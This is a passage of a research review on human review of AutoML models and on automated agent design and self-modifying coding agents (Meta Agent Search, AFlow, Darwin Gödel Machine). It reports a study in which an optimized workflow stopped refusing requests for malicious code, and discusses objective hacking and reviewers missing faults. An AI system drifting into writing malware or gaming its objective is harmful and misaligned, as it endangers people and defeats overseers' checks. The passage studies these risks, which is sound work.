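Wang and colleagues ran their experiment with 30 professional data scientists from one technology company. Each had up to 30 minutes to build the best model they could for predicting heart disease from 303 patients' records. Half used AutoDS, and half wrote code in a notebook, their usual working environment.

The researchers scored the models by ROC AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with heart disease a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Seven of the 15 people in the notebook group made a mistake that invalidated their result, such as reporting a score on the training data or using the wrong measure. Nobody in the AutoDS group made such a mistake. The AutoDS group averaged 0.919, and the other eight people in the notebook group averaged 0.899.

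Even so, the AutoDS users were less confident in their models than the notebook group (2.4 versus 3.3 out of 5). Their trust in AutoML tools in general rose from 2.7 to 3.5 during the session, and all 15 said they wanted to use AutoDS in their daily work. People can therefore like a tool and still doubt a particular model it built, and survey questions only about "trust in AutoML" may fail to separate the two attitudes.

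The experiment reveals little about how well the users reviewed the models. Eight of the 15 chose the model at the top of the leaderboard, and seven chose a lower-scoring one, in some cases after they had put time into it. With so few patients, a small difference in score may be noise, so these seven were not necessarily wrong. People who examined more pipelines tended to get better-scoring models, but that analysis fits 11 factors to 15 people and is weak evidence that longer review helps.

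Interacting with a model does not always make people trust it more. *Fits and Starts* (Crisan and Fiore-Gartland, 2021) cites an experiment in which people who gave feedback to a model became less confident in it, even when their feedback had made it more accurate.

### Seeing a design without understanding it

One of the 16 users Xin and colleagues interviewed gave his tool five out of five for visibility. He could log anything and look through every architecture it had tried. But he still had "no idea what it's doing", and would not vouch for a production model without hands-on experience of building it. Six of the 16 went back to building models by hand for critical projects, where they had to justify each choice to other people.

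Others worked out their own checks. Five of the 16 built a model by hand and compared it with the automated one. Sun, Song and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 users in 2022 for *AutoML in The Wild* and found similar habits. Three validated results manually, two tracked the product's process as it ran, and six made their own charts. In the AutoDS experiment, seven of the 15 users edited the generated code, partly to see whether the score changed as they expected. Two improved the score, two submitted slightly worse models, and three dropped their changes.

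How much people learn from an explanation depends on what they already know. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarizes a study in which 36 people with varied backgrounds used an explainable AutoML system. Only the machine learning experts gained a better understanding of the learning process. This is a problem for products marketed as usable without that expertise.

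### Finding planted faults

To measure how well people find faults, researchers have to know what the faults are, so Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted some for the study they report in *Interpreting Interpretability*. The participants were data scientists at a large technology company. The study did not use an AutoML product, but it used the kind of charts these products show.

Each of 11 participants received a dataset on income, a trained model and a tool for explaining the model's predictions. The researchers had built in six common problems and asked a question about each. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, so the model predicted unusually high incomes at that age. Anyone who expressed confusion or suspicion, or asked for more tests, got credit for finding the problem.

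Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems. Ten of the 11 doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, but only four noticed the problem with the ages, and only one noticed that three labels for federal employees meant the same thing. On average, they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

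Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with scrambled labels, so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. This group was less confident than the rest that the model was reasonable, but rated it just as ready for deployment and was no more likely to mention suspicions about the data or the model.

Some of the survey's participants saw a generalized additive model (GAM), which has a separate curve for each input, while others saw SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs afterwards. The GAM group read the charts more accurately and with less effort. When the labels were scrambled, making the explanations nonsensical, the GAM group was also less confident than the SHAP group that the model was reasonable. But the GAM group was no more likely to mention a suspicion, and the two groups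 gave similar deployment ratings.

Newer work on AI agents has similar findings. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small errors with large effects when they used the usual display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

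Some reviewers check models better because they know what to look for. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) describes analysts running quick sanity checks on the data, which required them to know how operations such as sums and averages should behave. One of Xin and colleagues' interviewees looked for target leakage, in which an input reveals the answer the model is meant to predict. He said the product detected leakage only when an input matched the answer almost perfectly, so he restructured the data by hand. A model with leakage would probably top the leaderboard, and a chart of its most important inputs would help only a reviewer who knew which of them would be unavailable in real use.

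| Study | Participants | Trust | Understanding | Fault-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drozdal and colleagues | 20 students | Ratings and willingness to deploy | Self-rated | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | 30 data scientists | Ratings | Comments only | Not tested; counted users' own mistakes |
| Interviews by Xin and colleagues and Sun and colleagues | 16 and 19 AutoML users | Described | Described | Described, not measured |
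| Kaur and colleagues | 11 data scientists, then 197 survey participants | Ratings and readiness to deploy | Tested with questions about the charts | Tested with planted faults |

### Evidence of over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount signs that it is wrong. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (2023) argues that users may scrutinize an AutoML model less than a hand-built one and assume that the product has optimized for the right goal. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect, and experiments with AutoML have not settled the question. In a study by Drozdal and colleagues, students became much more willing to deploy a model after seeing one more chart. In a study by Wang and colleagues, professionals had too little confidence in models that were better than their coworkers' work.

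Research on explanations in general is also divided. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers who had no stake in the task, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that resembled their own jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Kaur and colleagues' participants were experts doing a fairly realistic task and still missed most of the faults, but they would not have been accountable for the model afterwards.

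The studies give some support to sign-off by people who know the data, can run their own tests, and have something to compare the model with. This evidence comes mostly from interviews, and no AutoML study here compares reviewers who have these advantages with reviewers who lack them. The studies do not support the claim that showing reviewers more information is enough to make sign-off effective.

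### A few finished models

In all of these experiments, participants saw a few finished models for a short time. Drozdal and colleagues' students saw four, and AutoDS users saw at most eight. None of the participants had to approve a long series of revisions, compare each with the model it would replace, or notice that many small changes had added up to a large one. The studies therefore cannot show how attentive reviewers remain after fifty approvals, or whether a reviewer who catches a bad model would also catch a bad edit to a working one.

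AutoDS gives a rough idea of the reviewing workload. Its users waited about two minutes for the system to build its models, then spent nearly 14 minutes on the leaderboard and the model details before choosing one. The dataset was tiny, and building models on a larger one could take hours. But if a meta-agent produced a new candidate every few minutes, anyone reviewing at that pace would soon fall behind.

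The companies in Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's study were already under some of this pressure. The study drew on interviews with 29 people, eight of whom actively used AutoML. One manager described a push to cut as much of the manual work of looking at charts as possible. An analyst whose organization had too many candidate models wanted a predictive model to pick out the ones that deserved attention. Several interviewees also worried that colleagues would make serious mistakes without realizing it, and one wanted to restrict AutoML to trained data scientists.

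## Meta Agent Search and AFlow: language models that write agent pipelines

AutoML products search for a model that fits a table of data. By 2024, researchers were running the same kind of search over agents, with a language model writing each new design. Researchers often compare later systems with two published that year, Meta Agent Search and AFlow. Both search for a better harness around the model without changing its weights. They differ in how much the meta-agent writes from scratch.

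### How Meta Agent Search works

Hu and colleagues treat an agent as a piece of Python code. Before the search starts, they give the meta-agent a framework of fewer than 100 lines, with functions for querying a language model and formatting prompts. The meta-agent then has to write only one function, which receives a task and returns an answer, and it decides how that function produces the answer.

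The search has four steps, and the last three repeat:

1. The archive usually starts with agents that people designed. One is chain-of-thought, which asks the model to reason in writing before it answers. Another is Self-Refine, which has the model criticize and correct its own answer.
2. The meta-agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent and writes the code. It then reviews its proposal twice to check that the design is new.
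3. The framework runs the new agent on validation questions. If the code fails, the meta-agent revises it, up to five times.
4. The agent and its score go into the archive, and the next round begins.

The searches ran for 25 or 30 rounds. GPT-4 was the meta-agent, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 answered the questions inside each agent. The meta-agent received a score for each earlier design but no detailed logs of the design's mistakes. The meta-agent itself did not change during the search, and Hu and colleagues mention one that improves itself only as future work.

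The archive partly shows where a design came from. One search used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers the rule that turns one grid pattern into another. In round 3 the meta-agent wrote an agent that produces several answers, refines them and combines the best, and later designs kept this pattern. Rounds 5, 11 and 12 added three ideas: collecting varied feedback, using separate experts to judge traits such as simplicity, and simulating human feedback. The best agent combined all three. But the meta-agent reads the whole archive each time, so a new design has no single recorded parent, and anyone tracing its lineage has to infer from the code which earlier designs influenced it.

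### Gains, transfer and precautions

Hu and colleagues ran a separate search for each of four other benchmarks and tested the resulting agents on held-out questions. They compared these agents with seven hand-designed agents and with a method that improves only the prompt.

| Held-out test | Best hand-designed agent | Prompt optimization | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (DROP), F1 score out of 100 | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
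| Maths in several languages (MGSM) | 39.0% | 30.6% | 53.4% |
| Questions from many subjects (MMLU) | 65.9% | 67.6% | 69.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.6% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

The gains in reading and maths are large. In the last two rows, each figure has a margin of error of more than 3 points, so those differences could be noise. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge for many of the science and mixed-subject questions, which a better pipeline cannot supply. In reading and maths, many errors were probably mistakes the model could correct by checking its answer.

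Some of the designs also worked on tasks they had not been optimized for. The best agent from the maths search scored 69.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, where the best hand-designed agent scored 43.6%. The top three maths agents also beat the hand-designed ones on reading comprehension, scoring between 70.4 and 71.9. On MMLU they scored 62.4%, 67.0% and 64.8%, which is no clear improvement on the best hand-designed agent's 65.9%.

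The rankings changed when the agents ran on different models. Hu and colleagues took the three ARC agents with the best test scores under GPT-3.5 and ran them on stronger models. The agent that ranked third under GPT-3.5 came first on all the stronger models and scored 48.3% on Claude Sonnet. The other two scored 39.7% and 38.7% on Claude Sonnet, about the same as Self-Refine's 39.3%. A company that replaces the model in an approved pipeline should therefore test the pipeline again, even if the harness is unchanged.

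Hu and colleagues' safety precautions dealt mainly with the code the meta-agent wrote. They thought it highly unlikely that their models would write overtly malicious code, but recognized that the code could still do damage if the models lacked skill or were poorly aligned. They ran all of it in isolated containers, inspected it by hand for harmful behaviour, and put warnings in the software they released.

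They also argue that automated design can make agents safer, because it produces explicit workflows that people can read, control and audit. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, however, warns that complex systems generated inside an automated loop are difficult to audit before deployment. Neither paper tests its claim. The evaluator in Meta Agent Search measured only accuracy or F1, so it would not have penalized a design that made the underlying model less careful.

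### How AFlow searches

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a more structured search. It represents a workflow as nodes connected by code. Each node is one call to a language model, with four settings: the model, the prompt, the temperature (how random the output is) and the output format. AFlow fixes all of these except the prompt. The meta-agent, which the paper calls the optimizer, can change the prompts, the code that connects the nodes, and the choice of operators.

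Operators are ready-made combinations of nodes, which Zhang and colleagues took from existing research:

- Generate writes an answer, and Format puts it into the required form.
- Review and Revise criticizes an answer and rewrites it.
- Ensemble compares several answers and picks one.
- Test runs a program against known test cases, and asks for a correction if it fails.
- Programmer writes Python code for a problem and runs it.
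- Custom is a plain model call with whatever prompt the optimizer writes.

AFlow stores its designs as a tree, in which each node is a complete workflow and each branch is a modification. It searches this tree with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which balances going deeper into promising branches against trying others. The first node is an almost empty template. AFlow sets aside 20% of the benchmark for validation, runs the template on it five times, and keeps the questions whose scores vary most between runs. Each round of the search then has four stages.

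First, AFlow picks a workflow to modify from the current leaders and the original template. If s_i is the score of workflow i and n is the number of workflows to choose from, the chance of picking i is:

P(i) = λ · (1/n) + (1 − λ) · exp(α(s_i − s_max)) / Σ_j exp(α(s_j − s_max))

The first term gives every workflow an equal chance, and the second favours those with high scores. The main text sets λ to 0.2 and α to 0.4, but the pseudocode in the appendix swaps them. With λ = 0.2 and three leaders plus the template, each of the four has at least a 5% chance of being selected, so the search can always start again from the nearly empty template.

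In the second stage, the optimizer receives the chosen workflow, a record of earlier modifications to it and whether each one helped, and logs of predicted and correct answers. It then makes one modification, such as adding an operator or rewriting a prompt. In the third stage, AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the validation questions and averages the scores. Finally, it records the modification, the average score, and whether the new workflow scored higher than its parent. The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if the leading workflows stop improving.

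These records are easier to follow than the Meta Agent Search archive, since each design has one parent and a description of what changed. They also include failures. In a search on GSM8K, the optimizer added a review step in round 5 that altered answers without reasoning about them, and accuracy fell. In round 14 it added a step that rephrased each problem but overemphasized discounts, and accuracy fell again. The descriptions are imperfect evidence, because the optimizer writes them and the published algorithm doesn't compare them with the actual changes in the code.

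A small team can afford to run AFlow. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that a run of the recommended 20 rounds cost about $44 and produced a Python script.

### What each search space permits

| | Meta Agent Search | AFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Usually an archive of hand-designed agents | A nearly empty template |
| What the meta-agent writes | The whole function that turns a task into an answer | Prompts for Custom nodes, and the code that connects nodes and operators |
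| Ready-made parts | A few functions for model calls and formatting | Seven operators, most with their own built-in prompts |
| Outside the search | The meta-agent, the choice of model and the scoring | The optimizer, the model, its temperature, the output format and the scoring |
| Size of a change | A complete new agent | One modification to an existing workflow |

Meta Agent Search can produce designs that nobody has described before, including new tools and new ways of dividing up the work. This makes it hard to say in advance what a design cannot do. An agent written in ordinary Python can try anything its container allows, so the container sets the firmest limit.

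AFlow's search space is much more open than the closed menu in DARTS, even though AFlow also has a list of operators. A Custom node accepts any prompt, and the connecting code can contain loops and conditions. The optimizer's instructions even list machine learning techniques such as decision trees as options. Some of the limits, such as keeping the workflow's complexity at or below 10 and not rewriting the operators' own prompts, are only instructions in the optimizer's prompt, which a language model may fail to follow.

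The operators mostly save time. When Zhang and colleagues removed all of them except Custom, AFlow still reached 93.1% on GSM8K, compared with 93.5% in the main results, and produced an ensemble-like structure without a predefined operator for it. Removing an operator therefore doesn't guarantee that its behaviour won't appear in the designs. *A^2Flow* (2025) replaces the predefined operators with self-adaptive ones, so the set of operators itself needs review, as in AgentNAS.

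### Do the searches beat simpler methods?

Zhang and colleagues tested AFlow on six benchmarks in question answering, programming and maths, using GPT-4o mini to run the workflows. AFlow averaged 80.3%, compared with 76.0% for the best hand-designed method, which generates five answers and takes the most consistent one, and 72.8% for a single direct call to the model. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, AFlow scored 83.4% against 73.6% for the best hand-designed methods, but on GSM8K the difference was less than one percentage point.

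In the same comparison, Meta Agent Search averaged 67.2%, less than a single direct call to the model. It improved on the direct call in reading comprehension but did much worse in programming and maths, although maths was one of its best subjects in the original paper. The two papers used different models and partly different questions, and Zhang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system. Still, the conflicting results are a reason not to rely on one team's results for this kind of method.

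*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* examines whether the meta-agent learns anything from the archive. Its experiments use the Meta Agent Search loop and change only which earlier designs the meta-agent sees. In one version, the meta-agent sees every earlier design, as in the original. In another, it sees only the seven hand-designed agents that the search started with, so each new design is a fresh attempt. In a third, it sees the seven best designs so far.

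| Held-out score | Best hand-designed agent | All earlier designs shown | New designs ignored | Best seven shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

On average, the meta-agent did worse when it was shown all its earlier designs than when it was shown none. The version shown none, which is roughly random search, produced the largest average gain over the hand-designed agents. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking a capable model for many designs and keeping the best one. The paper favours showing the best seven designs, which did slightly better on the training questions, but this advantage disappeared on the held-out average. These averages cover only three runs, and results varied a lot between runs, so the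 order of the last two columns could easily change.

The agents also tended to succeed on the same questions, so a company would gain less from sending each question to the agent most likely to answer it. The overlap was especially strong when the meta-agent saw only the best seven earlier designs. Agents designed without seeing earlier ones covered the widest range of questions.

Designed agents usually cost more to run as well. Suppose a search costs C₀, the new agent costs c₁ per question and answers a share a₁ correctly, and the old agent costs c₀ per question and answers a share a₀ correctly. After n questions, the two have the same cost per correct answer when:

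(C₀ + n·c₁) / (n·a₁) = c₀ / a₀, which gives n = C₀ / (a₁·c₀/a₀ − c₁)

The denominator of the last fraction is positive only if the new agent costs less per correct answer, excluding the cost of the search. Otherwise, no amount of use will recover the cost of designing it. In the experiments, the version of the search that ignored earlier designs paid for itself on DROP and MMLU after about 15,000 questions. In the other cases, the search never paid for itself. This calculation suits work in which a wrong answer is worthless but does no harm, whereas a hospital might pay more per correct answer to get fewer errors.

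### Equal budgets and held-out tasks

Researchers have since moved from agents that answer single questions to agents that use tools over many steps. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, point out two problems with how this work measures success. A search runs the same tasks many times, so a fair comparison should give a simpler method as many attempts. Many papers also report final scores on the same tasks that guided the search.

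The main test used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a computer. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and the starting harness gave them only a command line. The test compared four methods, each limited to five rounds or attempts. The first kept the harness fixed and made five independent attempts. The second also kept it fixed but revised its previous attempt each time. The third used a system called Agentic Harness Engineering to evolve one harness for all the tasks, and the fourth revised the harness separately for each task.

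| Average over three models | Without test cases | With test cases: solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2% | not applicable |
| Independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Revised attempts | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One evolving harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Separate harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Neither way of changing the harness did better on average than the best simple method. When test cases were available, the evolving harness solved 69.7% of tasks per attempt, only 2.1 points more than the starting harness. Most of the apparent gain came from having five attempts, since a much better design should have made a single attempt succeed much more often.

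Wang and colleagues then split the tasks, using 45 to evolve the harness, 10 to choose the best version and 34 for the final test. The average score on the final test was 63.2% both before and after the search. With so few tasks and two runs, the test could have missed a small improvement, but it provides no evidence that the method's larger gains on tasks used in the search carry over to new ones.

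Wang and colleagues did not test Meta Agent Search or AFlow, so these results do not transfer directly to either system. The reported scores for both systems come from questions that the search had not optimized for. The concern about budgets applies more clearly to Meta Agent Search, because its comparison with hand-designed agents does not hold running costs equal. Zhang and colleagues measured cost and found that AFlow's workflows let some cheaper models beat more expensive ones for less money.

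Wang and colleagues found that agents scored higher in long games when they could rewrite their own memory, skills and tools as they played. They tested this on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games in which the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Scores depend on how many levels the agent completes and how efficiently it plays compared with a person. With Claude Opus 4.8, an agent that kept revising its attempts with a strong, fixed harness averaged 43.3, while one that could also make these changes averaged 77.5. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the average rose from 21.1 to 38.2.

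Notes in memory explain only part of this. Agents that could change only their memory averaged 59.3 with Claude Opus 4.8. Agents with full freedom also wrote small tools, for example to compare successive frames of a game. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100. The gains were smaller on five strategy and adventure games from another benchmark, EdgeBench. There, the average over 12 hours of play rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

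In these experiments the agent adapted to each game separately, and nobody tested the resulting harness on a new game. The experiments are good evidence that changing a harness can help with an unfamiliar, difficult task that gives frequent feedback. Changing the harness while the agent is working also creates a problem for human sign-off, because a person who approves it beforehand has not seen the version that finishes the job.

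### An optimized coding workflow that stopped refusing

All these comparisons measure how well an agent does its task. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, asked what else changes during the search. They used AFlow to improve a workflow for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and then tested whether the resulting workflow would write malicious software.

The starting workflow made a single call to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. After 20 rounds, Shao and colleagues selected the workflow with the best HumanEval result. They tested it and the starting workflow on RedCode-Gen, a benchmark of 160 requests for eight types of malicious code. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a workflow declined, and the attack success rate is the share that it carried out, according to the benchmark's automated judge.

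| | Before the search | After 20 rounds | After a warning in the selection prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HumanEval validation problems | 81.6% | 93.3% | not reported |
| Refusal rate | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Attack success rate | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The number of refused requests fell from 58 to 9, and the number of successful attacks rose from 87 to 133. The search had made the workflow better at programming, as intended. Nobody had attacked the system or trained the model on harmful examples, and the model's weights had not changed.

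The final workflow was an ensemble that asked the model for three independent solutions and then asked it to pick one. Shao and colleagues blame the selection step, where they found the model could pick a more detailed answer even when it was more dangerous. In their example, the request is for a program that sends spam from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled by a central server. Two of the solutions only print a message saying they have contacted the server. The third contains code to connect to it and receive commands.

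The selection step is supposed to choose the most consistent solution. A simple vote would have favoured one of the two similar programs, but the model chose the third program because it followed the request's description most fully. This is a sensible way to choose for an ordinary programming problem, but when the request is for malware, it selects the most harmful solution.

The same ensembling could also remove refusals. Suppose a workflow makes three attempts, each refuses independently with probability r, and the selection step always picks code over a refusal. The workflow then refuses only when all three attempts do, which happens with probability r³. For r = 0.363 this gives 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. The match may be a coincidence, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again, which would make the attempts far from independent. But the calculation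 shows that an ensemble can lose most of its refusals even if each attempt is as likely to refuse as before. It also suggests that the effect depends on the starting model's refusal rate. If each attempt refused 99% of the time, the ensemble would still refuse 97% of the time.

The same model wrote the solutions and selected among them, so the selection step was not an independent check. A model that writes malware when asked may also rate that malware highly. Shao and colleagues did not try a different model as the selector, and they tested workflow optimization on only this model. They report results for one optimized workflow on one benchmark of harmful requests, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere. They also did not measure how often the model refused in each of the three attempts before selection, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the selection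 step and how much from the prompts, which AFlow can also rewrite.

A second experiment suggests that the problem can also occur without an ensemble. Shao and colleagues gave the same model a memory of its earlier work on HumanEval instead of a new workflow. Its refusal rate fell from 46.3% to 11.9%, and the attack success rate rose from 53.1% to 75.0%.

### Why reading the workflow would not have helped

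Hu and colleagues expect readable workflows to make agents easier to audit, and this workflow was very readable. It makes three attempts and picks one. Engineers often combine several answers to improve accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues' published workflow for MBPP begins the same way. A reviewer would find no instruction to ignore safety in the code. The fault was in how this particular model behaved when choosing among three answers to a harmful request, and the reviewer could discover that only by making such requests.

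Restricting the search space would not have prevented it either. Ensemble is one of AFlow's predefined operators, so it would be on any list of approved parts. A complete log would show that a familiar step had improved accuracy, with no failed test or suspicious edit nearby. An engineer asked to sign off would have little reason to object to a gain of almost 12 points from a standard technique.

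The evaluator did not measure refusal, a behaviour that the developers would have wanted to keep. HumanEval contains ordinary programming problems, and an agent never scores a point by refusing one, so a workflow that refuses less can only do better or the same. This differs from objective hacking because the gain in programming was real.

### The fix that Shao and colleagues tested

Shao and colleagues added a sentence to the selection step's prompt telling the model to avoid unsafe or harmful solutions. Attack success fell from 83.1% to 77.5%, and refusals rose from 5.6% to 13.1%. The warning reversed only about a fifth of the increase in attack success and a quarter of the loss in refusals. One possible reason is that the selector cannot choose a safe answer when all three candidates are harmful.

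They describe the warning as a patch that developers can add only after someone has found the fault. Before a search begins, nobody knows which steps the final workflow will contain, so developers would have to put a warning into every step that might need one. The paper also does not report the patched workflow's programming score, so the warning's effect on ordinary performance is unknown.

Shao and colleagues also propose, but did not test, a checklist for deploying agents that change themselves. It includes isolated execution, a permanent log of every change, a working rollback, and human review of any attempt to alter the agent's basic goals or safety constraints. Such a review would probably have missed this case, because adding an ensemble does not look like a change to a goal.

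A more relevant item on the list is running every changed component through safety tests before it goes live. If AFlow's promotion gate had included the 160 requests from RedCode-Gen, with a rule that the number of refusals must not fall, it would have rejected the final workflow. Such a gate protects only the behaviours that someone thought to test. If the optimizer also receives the gate's results, the developers need a second, held-out set of safety tests.

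## The Darwin Gödel Machine: a coding agent that edits its own code

In Meta Agent Search and AFlow, the meta-agent stays the same while the agents it designs change. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Sakana AI and researchers at the University of British Columbia released in 2025, removes most of the separation between the two. It is a coding agent that works to improve its own code, so each new version can do the next round of editing. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 with a much stricter rule for accepting changes.

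### Changes that require a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world by some ordinary method, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function u. This is usually the total reward the program can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher generates possible rewrites and proofs about them until it proves a statement of this form:

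u(make this rewrite now) > u(keep the current code and go on searching)

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later, so if the axioms are consistent, a rewrite that passes is better than waiting for any alternative. The same rule lets the program replace its proof searcher, or even u, if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old u.

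The program has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof in a given formal system. Proofs of other true statements would take more time or memory than a real computer has.

A proof also guarantees a benefit only as u defines it. Schmidhuber gives the example of a task that gives the most reward for repeating one simple action as fast as possible. The program may then delete most of its slower software, including the proof searcher. If u rewards the wrong thing, the program can prove that a bad change is an improvement. The DGM replaces proofs with tests, which give weaker evidence that a change raises the score, but objective hacking is possible with either.

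### One round of self-modification

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change will improve a coding agent. A tool for running tests, for example, might help one agent and confuse another. The researchers therefore score each new version on one of two coding benchmarks: SWE-bench, in which agents fix reported problems in real Python projects, or Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages.

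The first agent consists of a language model with a command line and a tool that can only view or overwrite whole files. The model's weights never change. Each round has six steps:

1. An outer program chooses a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working descendants.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed.
3. The same model proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
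4. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes the change in its own code, which produces a new agent.
5. The outer program tests the new agent on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140.
6. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

In the first step, an agent with score α and n working children gets this weight:

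w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1 / (1 + n)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the outer program is almost three times as likely to choose it. The program can choose any agent except one with a perfect score.

An agent enters the archive whatever its score, even if it does worse than its parent. The score affects only how often the agent becomes a parent. This was useful in the SWE-bench run, where two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents. About half of the 80 agents generated in that run could still edit code.

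In the second step, o1 also receives the benchmark's private tests, which the coding agent never has access to while solving a task. Answers could leak from these tests into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and modifications and found no sign of memorized solutions.

### What the 2025 version achieved

After 80 rounds, the best agent scored 50.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On the Polyglot tasks used in the search, the best agent scored 38.0% and the first agent 14.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which the search had not used, and the agents scored 14.2% and 30.7%, respectively. This smaller gain is the better estimate of how much the agent improved at Polyglot. The SWE-bench score has no such check, and it covers at most 200 tasks from three projects, with about three quarters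 of the tasks coming from the web framework Django.

Most of the successful changes were ordinary engineering. The agent learned to view selected lines of a file, replace specific text, and retry when its answer was empty or changed only test files. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. Shao and colleagues blamed this kind of selection step for the loss of refusals in their AFlow experiment. The DGM's benchmarks did not measure refusals either.

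Zhang and colleagues tested the main ideas with two ablations. One kept the first agent as the editor throughout, much as Meta Agent Search keeps its meta-agent fixed. The other dropped the archive and always modified the latest working version. They also tried a version that always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot tasks used in the search |
|---|---|---|
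| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive mattered most, because without it one bad edit damages every later version. Self-modification added 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot, but the system with a fixed editor still achieved more than half of the total gain on each. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the Polyglot gap is probably more than noise. However, spending was not equal, since the full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, while the first two ablations cost about $10,000 each.

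Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improvements depended on a particular model or benchmark.

| Test | First agent | Best agent from the search |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Designed on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
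| Designed on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent designed on SWE-bench transferred well to other models and to Polyglot. The agent designed on Polyglot, using o3-mini, gained only about one point when it ran on a different model. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence of general improvements, but the Polyglot evidence is weak.

These scores are from 2025, when the best human-designed open-source agent scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later self-improving system that reached 78.3% on a 60-task version of SWE-bench and 93.3% on Polyglot. That system used a newer model, so the difference does not measure progress in self-modification alone.

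### What later systems can edit

The DGM could rewrite its own prompts, tools and workflow, but not the step that decided what to improve, which relied on a hand-written prompt. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues made that step part of the editable program. The half of the program that makes modifications starts with only an instruction to change any part of the code.

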